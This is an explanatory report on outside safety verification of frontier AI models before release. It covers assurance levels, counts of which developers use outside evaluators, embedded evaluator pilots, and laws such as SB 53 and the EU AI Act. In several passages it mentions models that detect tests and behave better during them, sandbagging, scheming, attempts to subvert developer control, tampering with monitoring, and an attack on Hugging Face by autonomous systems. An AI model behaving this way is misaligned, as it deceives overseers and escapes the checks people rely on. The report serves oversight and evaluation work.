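# Outside safety verification of AI before release: whether it is becoming standard practice, and what would show that it works

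## What safety verification before release is, and what would make it standard practice

In safety verification before release, people outside an AI company check its claims about the safety of a new model before customers can use it. The checkers are private research organisations and a few government institutes. They usually examine narrow questions, such as whether the model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon or whether it deceives the people who supervise it. The practice dates from 2023 and grew out of voluntary agreements by companies.

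### Developers, documents and evaluators

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the best current performance. The cutoff for "near" is a convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes companies whose models are up to one year behind the best systems on a broad set of general tests, so a company that stops improving its models can drop out of the group. The paper excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model.

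Developers normally publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that most frontier developers publish something of this kind. A safety case is a more exacting document. It is a structured argument that an activity is adequately safe, and it sets out the evidence, assumptions and remaining risks so that a reader can challenge any step. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives an example of a claim in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". A reviewer would check the test results behind that claim, look for unstated assumptions, and ask under what conditions it would stop being true.

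OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) traces the company's use of outside testers to 2023, when it gave independent teams early versions of GPT-4. Several organisations now do this work, and four come up repeatedly.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer by themselves. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. Apollo Research, which started in 2023, tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developer did not intend. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before public release in 2024 and says it ran evaluations for all the major laboratories in 2025.

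The other two belong to governments. The British one, the AI Security Institute, was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It has been building a testing team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

Its American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These allow government tests before and after release (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*). By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements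 to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

The American centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and had no permanent director in early November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Federal policy was also unsettled. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Also in September,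 after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field use these words loosely. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* used "third-party AI assessment" for arrangements ranging from audits of a single use of AI to proposals for a government body that approves systems before release. The differences between these arrangements matter quite a lot for judging whether a safety claim is true.

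An evaluation measures what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Verification checks whether a specific claim by the developer is true. If an outside team finds that a model solves 30% of a set of hard hacking tasks, it has evaluated the model. But it has not verified the developer's claim that its filters block nearly all requests for help with malware, because the team never tested the filters. An audit is broader than either. It is a structured outside review of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using non-public information.

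Outsiders can also verify safety without running new tests. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them to be dangerous. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment to run such experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and gave outside reviewers several weeks with the methods and results. Although no outsider repeated the experiments, this review was closer to verification than much independent testing is.

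The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between outsiders who confirm a developer's work, those who test the same safety claim with their own methods, and those who only provide expertise or extra staff. A company that brings in virologists because it employs none is acting sensibly, but this mostly adds capacity, and under a strict definition it would not count as a check on the company.

### What might count as a check

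Whether an exercise counts as outside safety verification before release depends on who did it, what they could see and when, how much they covered, what the findings could affect, and who could read them. Each criterion can be read leniently or strictly, so two honest people can disagree about whether the same release was verified.

On a lenient definition, an evaluator is independent if it is a separate organisation from the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic met that definition when they assessed each other's systems in 2025, although they are direct competitors. The more common worry is money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in fees or in credits for using its models. Some decline, and the company says that payment never depends on the result. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them.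 In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and setting up a separate team to build monitoring products for AI agents. Government institutes have no such commercial ties but can come under other pressures. Two former officials told the Associated Press in the autumn of 2026 that staff at the US centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and some critics feared that this could lead to altered or muted findings.

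With black-box access, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also inspect its internal workings. Grey-box access covers the range between. It matters about as much whether evaluators can switch off the safety filters, read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), or see the company's own test results. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as the public. Some models can tell a test from real use and may behave better during the test, so good behaviour seen from outside proves less than it once did. Apollo Research argues for white-box access for this reason.

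Release means making a model available to customers or the public. Use inside the developer's own company is called internal deployment, and a model can spend months writing the company's code before any outsider sees it. A check that finishes the day before release therefore comes too late to prevent problems during internal use. The developer may also change the model or connect it to new tools after the test. The AI Security Institute has therefore suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life, such as when it overtakes the previous best model during training, when the developer adds a tool like web search, and when outside research gives users new ways to draw abilities out of it. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests on the final version could not have caught recent incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problems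 arose much earlier in development.

An accurate check can still mislead if people take the part it examined for the whole, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor may examine the best-behaved model in a company's range and miss a riskier one. The company may loosen a filter after the test, so the tested set-up is no longer in use. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe once engineers combine them into an agent that works for hours. The public product may be well defended while the model's weights sit on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could take them and run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also found that assessments up to the end of 2025 focused heavily on the technical systems, often just the models, and comparatively little on how companies make safety decisions.

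Another question is what a company must do when an outside evaluator finds a problem. OpenAI says outside assessment helps inform its deployment decisions, but it still makes those decisions itself. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes outside assessment as a complement to internal processes, which developers may use where they consider it appropriate. A lenient standard would accept this, since companies often follow advice they pay for. A stricter standard would require the company to delay the release after an adverse finding, or at least to respond in writing.

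Publication is the last step, and its importance is easy to underrate. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and the testing firm Irregular have all published reports after such reviews, but readers cannot see what an evaluator took out. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, has issued public reports on unreleased models independently of their developers and plans to keep doing so when it thinks transparency calls for it. But Brundage and colleagues note that some system cards do not even name the evaluators. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the US centre had stopped making its reports public.

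### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade checks by how much confidence they can support. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. The costs below are their loose estimates, given "with very high uncertainty", and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Usual length | Rough cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
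|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, a small team examines one system. It gets black-box access to several versions, can read the chain of thought and turn the filters on and off, and sees a limited set of internal documents. It can reach only a modest conclusion, such as "in three weeks of testing we found no evidence that this system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." The team can find dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out, and safeguards that fail in basic ways. It will probably miss abilities that take more skill to draw out, and it can't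 tell whether staff do what the company's documents describe. A level 1 audit won't find anything the company hides on purpose, and its conclusions quickly become outdated.

In a Level 2 audit, which takes months, auditors read the full safety case, interview staff in several departments, inspect records of decisions, and rerun a sample of the company's tests to see whether they get the same results. They look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers get. They can conclude that the company followed its own rules for a given release, and can catch careless work or selective reporting of favorable results. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is running an elaborate fraud.

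Level 3 reverses the default, so everything the company does is in scope unless otherwise agreed. Auditors stay for years, have white-box access to all models, can examine any decision or process, and review major ones as they happen. Their pay must come from outside the company. They could state that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size had taken place, because they would have accounts of how the company used its computing power. Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment itself, could still fool them, so the authors think a deeply suspicious party would not rely on level 3 where the stakes are very high.

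Level 4 is for that suspicious party. It is modeled on arms control, and one proposed use is checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Auditors assume that the company, or a state behind it, is actively trying to cheat. They rely on tamper-evident logs, hardware that can prove what it has been running, unannounced inspections, and bounties for whistleblowers. They could then certify that a company had kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them. The only remaining ways to cheat would be evasion techniques that nobody has thought of or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

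The authors call level 1 the peak of current practice because, in their survey of the field at the end of 2025, even the better assessments were single snapshots under private contracts, mostly through black-box access. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model undermines the company's own work) among the first audits to reach level 1. They also concede that some other fields would not call work at this level an audit.

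Levels 3 and 4 were out of reach mainly because usable tools did not exist. Accounting for all of a company's computing power is technically hard. Secure systems that let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets had worked only on small models that were not in commercial use. Institutions were lacking too, since level 3 needs accredited auditors and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself.

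An obvious weakness of the scale is that interested parties helped draw it up. Its more than forty authors include staff of Apollo Research, which has reported fast-growing market demand for its evaluations and could gain if companies buy deeper audits. METR staff also took part, though METR accepts no funding from AI companies. But the group judged the field's existing work unfavorably, including that of their own employers. The forecast date for level 2 had passed by December 2026, so it is fair to ask whether a given recent assessment reached that level.

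### Three strengths of "standard practice"

"Standard practice", like "verification", can have a weaker or stronger meaning. In the weakest sense, it is a custom that most leading developers follow. A count can establish this if it specifies whether it is counting developers or releases. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that it was describing current and emerging practice, since prescribed standards did not yet exist. At the end of that year, Brundage and colleagues found that participation was voluntary and concentrated in a few companies. A custom can be quite robust, but a developer in a hurry can drop it and may face no consequences.

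A duty to explain is stronger. The developer may still skip the outside check, but must then say so and give its reasons to someone entitled to an answer, such as a regulator or a large customer. Company law has long used this rule, known as "comply or explain". The most telling evidence would be what a developer had to say after skipping the check.

In its strongest form, safety verification is a condition of release, so the developer cannot release a model without it. Someone other than the developer must then have the power to block a release, and the best proof of that power would be a release they had stopped.

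How strongly a check is required is separate from how good the check is. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A company can also volunteer for a deep audit without its rivals doing the same. Brundage and colleagues worry about that outcome because the careful company bears costs that the others avoid, while the public stays exposed to the least careful companies. Apollo Research adds that reviews of how models were trained must become the norm before outside experts can spread their effort over several developers.

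### One release under two definitions

An invented developer, Halden, plans to release a model on 1 June. It will claim in the system card that the model's safeguards keep a novice from getting serious help with a biological weapon. Halden's engineers have used the model to write code since March. On 4 May the company gives a nonprofit evaluator three weeks of access to a near-final version, with the filters on and off and the chain of thought visible, and pays it a fee. The evaluator runs its own tests of biological knowledge and hacking skill, and finds the model somewhat stronger than the last one. On 27 May Halden retrains the model a little to make it less wordy and connects it to web search. Halden releases the model on time. The system card names the evaluator and summarises its findings in two paragraphs, which Halden approved.

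Under a loose definition, a release counts as verified if an organisation outside the developer tested the model beforehand and the developer disclosed the testing. Halden's release qualifies. A stricter definition might require that an evaluator with no financial tie to the developer used non-public information to confirm a specific safety claim about the system customers received. It might also require that the evaluator could have delayed the release and published its conclusions in its own words. Halden does reasonably well on access, providing about what level 1 calls for, but fails the other requirements. It paid the evaluator, then released a different version of the model from the one the evaluator saw, with a new tool attached. If the evaluator had found something alarming on 25 May, Halden alone would have decided what to do about it. Halden also approved the only public account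 of the evaluation.

The worst failure is probably one of scope, because Halden's claim was about its safeguards and the evaluator measured the model's knowledge. Even with no fee, no late changes and an uncensored report, nobody outside the company would have checked the claim about novices. Halden could have fixed this fairly easily by asking the evaluator to spend one of its three weeks trying to get past the filters. A survey using the loose definition of verification would count Halden and a survey using the strict one would not, so a percentage reported without its definition is close to useless.

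A reader who wants to judge the practice as a whole still needs to answer three questions. How common is outside verification, under a stated definition and at a stated date? How thorough are the checks, and how much do they rely on the company's own claims? Does less harm follow a release when outsiders have verified the system first?

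## Counting the developers that use outside evaluators

An adoption rate depends on which developers are counted and what counts as adoption. A reasonable starting list has twelve developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) in China. For each developer's newest flagship model, the relevant facts are whether an outside evaluator is on record by name, whether it tested the model before release, how much time and what access it had, and whether it published anything itself.

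A different list of twelve developers would give a different count. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve developers that had published such policies. Only seven of them are on the list above, and the other five are Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA. METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve policies, so a count based on policies could be 100%. But those provisions describe what companies intend to do, and they are very weak evidence of whether anyone outside the company tested a particular model.

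### Rules for the count

Each question needs four possible answers. "Yes" and "no" mean a developer or evaluator has said so. "Not stated" means the public documents don't contain the answer. "Not checked" means the count doesn't cover the document where the answer would be.

A developer that says it used no outside evaluators is easily confused with one that doesn't say whether it did. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, sent developers a questionnaire that let them answer that they had commissioned no outside testing before release (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). System cards don't have a set question like this, and a company that skipped outside testing has little reason to mention it.

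With so many unknowns, the result should be a range, from the count if every unknown is a failure to the count if every unknown is a pass. If the range is wide, the way to narrow it is to read more documents.

### The twelve developers in December 2026

The count uses documents from 2026 only for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. For five of the other developers, the table relies on the Future of Life Institute's assessment from November 2025, which covers older models.

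| Developer | Model | Named outside evaluator | Tested before release | Time and access | Evaluator published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | AI Security Institute, SecureBio, Sequitur Research | Yes | 18 days for SecureBio; versions with and without safeguards | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Yes, an early version | Time not checked; prompts and answers, plus company information | Yes, after Anthropic could edit |
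| Meta | Muse Spark, May 2026 | Apollo Research | Not checked | Not checked | Short summary |
| Google | 2026: not checked. 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Outside testers, no names | Yes | 3 to 5 weeks; prompts and answers, filters off | Not stated |
| xAI | 2026: not checked. 2025: Grok-4 | Outside testers, no names | Yes | Over 5 weeks; version without safety training or filters | Not stated |
| Zhipu | 2026: not checked. 2025: GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Unclear | Time not stated; version without safety training or filters | Not stated |
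| DeepSeek | 2026: not checked. 2025: R1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Alibaba | 2026: not checked. 2025: Qwen3-Max | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Amazon | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Mistral | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
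| Moonshot | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

OpenAI's entry is the best documented. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its team got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its report on 2 December. OpenAI's system card has a section on findings by Britain's AI Security Institute. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses them under the heading "Misaligned!". *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) notes that the card also includes a test by Sequitur Research of how much simulated laboratory work the model can do alone. OpenAI published the card on release day, so both organisations must have done their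 tests before then.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two models released on 9 November, which are the same system with stronger and weaker safeguards. The evaluator on record is METR (2026), which assessed whether the model could automate AI research. METR recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

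Meta's row has less evidence behind it. Muse Spark is the only Meta model listed among the system-card assessments in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Apollo gives a date of 26 May 2026 but doesn't say when it did the testing. Meta may also have released a newer model since then.

### Three denominators

Three of the twelve developers have a named outside evaluator for a 2026 model. None of the other nine is confirmed to have gone without one, so the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. If developers also need evidence that the test came before release to be counted, Meta drops out and the minimum falls to two of twelve, or 17%.

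If older readings are used in place of some of the missing ones, four of the twelve developers name an evaluator (33%) and six report some kind of outside testing (50%). These figures are rough because they mix documents about a year apart.

Counting by release can give a different result from counting by developer, even for a company that does well. OpenAI published at least five system cards or addenda in the autumn of 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came first, on 3 September, and has sections on outside tests by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a specialised life-sciences model, on 30 October. The GPT-6.2 card came last. Outside evaluators are on record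 for the first and last of these, and the middle three are "not checked". So OpenAI scores 100% as a developer, but its score by document could be as low as 40%.

The share is lower still when counted by model. The five documents cover seven models or updates, because two of them describe a pair. Outside evaluations are on record for only two of the seven (29%), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. This doesn't show that OpenAI neglected the other five, but it does mean that the statement "OpenAI has its models tested by outsiders" can be true even when most of its models have no outside evaluation on record.

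The third denominator is usage, which is probably closest to what the public cares about. Each developer counts in proportion to how much people use its models, so the floor is the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. To illustrate with invented figures, if the three handled 70% of all AI use, the floor would rise from 25% to 70% without any change in anyone's behaviour. If half of that 70% ran on smaller, cheaper models with no evaluator on record, the floor would drop to 35%.

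Calculating actual usage shares would require all twelve companies to report usage by model in the same unit. For models with downloadable weights, even the developer can't know the total, because other people run copies on their own machines. A usage-weighted rate is still worth estimating, but the assumed usage shares should appear next to it.

### The reading from November 2025 and the trend since 2023

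The Future of Life Institute reviewed eight developers in November 2025 and recorded which evaluators they named, what access those evaluators had, for how long, and on what terms they could publish. Five reported some outside testing: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Zhipu. The institute listed outside testing as "not mentioned" for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

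The same eight rows support several rates:

| What counts as adoption | Developers out of 8 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any outside testing reported | 5 | 63% |
| Outside evaluator named | 3 | 38% |
| A named evaluator's full report on record as published | 1 | 13% |

The only case in the bottom row is GPT-5, on which METR published a full report. By citing different rows, a campaigner and a company spokesman could both quote this table accurately and give figures fifty percentage points apart.

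The institute also asked when outside tests took place relative to a company's internal use of its model, which most counts leave out. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after its own staff were already using the model widely. xAI said that all its outside tests finished before broad internal use, and Zhipu said the same about its outside tests for scheming, situational awareness (roughly, whether a model knows what it is and when someone is testing it) and hacking. Both companies reported this themselves in the survey. The evaluator Zhipu named also worked on "general safety issues", so Zhipu's statement about timing may not cover that evaluator at all.

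No data series tracks adoption rates back to 2023 using a single definition, but there is some useful partial evidence. The teams that tested GPT-4 in 2023 had early versions. For GPT-4o the following year, METR and Apollo Research did their assessments only after OpenAI had released the text-only version, according to the passage quoted in *GPT-4o System Card*. By July 2025, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators of its o3 model received both early versions and the final launch candidates. It named five organisations for o3, and nine for GPT-5 a few months later.

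Apollo Research's list gives the longest run of data from one evaluator. It has 16 entries between August 2024 and July 2026: three in the last five months of 2024, seven in 2025, and six in the first seven months of 2026. Every entry in 2024 was for an OpenAI model. The first entry for an Anthropic model came in May 2025, and the first for a Meta model came a year later. The list now covers more developers, but twelve of the 16 entries are for OpenAI models. It also can't be used to calculate the share of releases that get outside evaluation, because it leaves out releases that Apollo never saw.

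The clearest change since the November 2025 reading is that Meta, which named no outside evaluator for Llama 4, named one for Muse Spark. If the other seven developers had not changed, the share naming an evaluator would have risen from three of eight to four. The depth of evaluation seems to have changed less. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator to GPT-5 was between two and three weeks, and SecureBio's 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra fall in the same range.

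### Models that a count of flagships misses

Among the eight models in the 2025 reading, three had downloadable weights: Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6. Of these, only GLM-4.6 had outside testing reported by its developer, Zhipu, compared with four of the five developers of closed models. The sample is tiny, and two of the three open models were also Chinese, so it is hard to tell whether open weights or country of origin explains the gap. The gap still matters because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Outsiders can test an open model as thoroughly as they like after release, but by then the results can't affect the decision to release it.

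Chinese developers raise a separate classification problem. Zhipu's evaluator, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is subordinate to the country's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A count that accepts the British and American government institutes as outside evaluators should accept the Academy too, at least in terms of separation from the developer. The 2025 reading does not establish whether "general safety issues" include the dangers that the British institute tests for.

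Outside testing has covered several minor versions, at least at OpenAI. Apollo's list includes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, all within nine months. The record is patchy for addenda and refreshes of smaller models.

A count of releases leaves out models that a company uses only internally. METR tested some of these in early 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with access to the most capable internal models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic (participants as listed in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*). METR deliberately organized the exercise by company rather than by release, so those developers get no credit for it in a count of releases.

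### Entries that mislead

Entries with unnamed evaluators are the hardest to interpret, because outsiders can't check whether the evaluators are competent or even independent. Google DeepMind described its testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro only as civil society and commercial organisations, and xAI did not describe its testers at all. But anonymity is poor evidence of weak testing, because both companies reported giving their testers more time than OpenAI gave for GPT-5. Google's arrangement counts as outside testing, but a bigger issue than anonymity is that the company drew the conclusions itself. The outside groups chose their own methods and handed over their data, and then Google's own experts rated how severe the problems were and wrote the reports.

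Tests of early versions can also inflate a count. METR's later work refers to the version of Mythos 5.2 it examined as "Model 3 Early", and Anthropic had almost seven weeks to change the model afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra changed substantially in less time than that. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. With the outer filters off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of these requests. The updated version refused all of them. If SecureBio's access had ended in October, its published figure would have described a version that OpenAI never released.

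OpenAI distinguishes red teaming, in which testers attack a system's safeguards to find holes, from independent evaluation, though the two are often counted together. It says red teaming stress-tests particular safeguards and supplies data for building evaluations, whereas independent evaluators apply their own methods to reach a conclusion about a risk. The nine organisations it named for GPT-5 include Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the red team of Microsoft, a business partner. Excluding those three leaves six. Red teaming is useful and finds real holes, but a company can commission a great deal of it without anyone outside giving an opinion on whether the model is safe.

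Sometimes the label is fair but suggests more outside testing than took place. In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that "external testing" by METR had produced findings consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research was low. METR (2026) called its work a preliminary assessment. It relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR added a small number of its own tests over 10 business days. Its agreement with Anthropic is some evidence that the risk was low, but weaker evidence than if METR had started from its own measurements.

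One entry on Apollo's list, Claude Opus 4.6, should not count as a pass under any definition. In February 2026, Apollo examined a version of the model and then declined to give any formal assessment. A survey that counts every release with an outside evaluator in its record would still count this one. People have also credited METR with more than it did. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

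On the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, neither SecureBio's report nor the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was public. Both appeared about two weeks later. A count made on release day would have missed them, so it makes sense to wait a month or so before recording that an evaluator has not published.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026

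Almost everything in the table concerns a finished or nearly finished model. In September 2026, the two companies with the fullest records promised to give outsiders access earlier. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to give "employee-like access" to teams that could verify whether the companies kept to their safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September, after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems.

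Other companies offered less specific ideas. Google was discussing an industry standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Elon Musk proposed that rivals, including several Chinese companies, test each other's models before release.

Evaluators mostly welcomed the pledges but wanted the terms in writing. According to TechCrunch reporting relayed by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, neither company had said which evaluators it would admit, when, to which systems, or what they could publish. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, explained that evaluators can compare the intermediate versions of a model saved during training to find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared, then look at which training exercises rewarded it. Within the week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the arrangement, as reported in The News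 International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 22 September OpenAI added that outside groups could assess models during training, but it still named no partner and gave no terms, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

Anthropic delivered first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Three weeks after the announcement,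 METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This assessment drew on much more internal information than METR had when it looked at Mythos 5.2 in September, and METR now refers readers of the earlier summary to the new one.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it introduced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
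- METR intends to search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings.

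Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the last of these looks a lot like contract work. A strict count would therefore leave it out.

Critics compared OpenAI's programme with what Altman had said. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to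 more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The critics are right about the wording of the September pledge. Assessors who can't read internal messages and need permission to speak to most employees don't have employee-like access. But they have much more access than OpenAI gave before. The deepest access that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 was the ability to send prompts to a version without safeguards. The new assessors can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions, depending on the task. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly how redactions limit its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for doing this voluntarily, but thinks its silence about Altman's pledge is probably a retreat.

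These arrangements are hard to record in a table of releases. OpenAI announced its pilot one day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pilot can't count as a pre-release check on that model. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027.

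## Finding out whether laws and agreements require it

Anthropic and OpenAI invited the teams now working inside them. Other developers need not invite anyone unless a law or an agreement requires it, and as of 6 December 2026 very few do. None of the main American laws and agreements in force requires developers to have outsiders check a model before release. The European Union comes closest to requiring it, through a code that companies may choose to sign.

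Five questions help distinguish a requirement from a statement of intent: whom the instrument covers, who does the checking, whether the check comes before or after release, who can stop a release, and what happens if a developer refuses. The table below gives the answers for six instruments. Three are laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act, which has a code of practice for general-purpose models. The other three are President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the accord he signed with six companies on 29 September, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November.

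| Instrument | Who is covered | Who checks | Before or after release | Who can stop a release | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Makers of models with "systemic risk"; the code covers only signatories | Independent evaluators the developer appoints, with two exceptions | Before | The European Commission can request withdrawal | Fines of up to 3% of turnover for breaking the Act |
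| SB 53, California | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in revenue | Nobody has to | Disclosure due by release | Nobody, under this law | Up to $1 million per violation for not disclosing |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same companies | Nobody has to | Disclosure due by release | Nobody, under this law | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Executive order of 2 June and its framework | Top closed American models | Federal agencies | Before, for up to 30 days | Nobody, under the order | No penalty |
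| White House accord | Six companies | An auditor each company hires | Not tied to release | Nobody | No penalty |
| Paris Call | Ten companies | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No deadline | No such power reported | No penalty reported |

### Europe's duty to test or explain

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks before it goes on the EU market.

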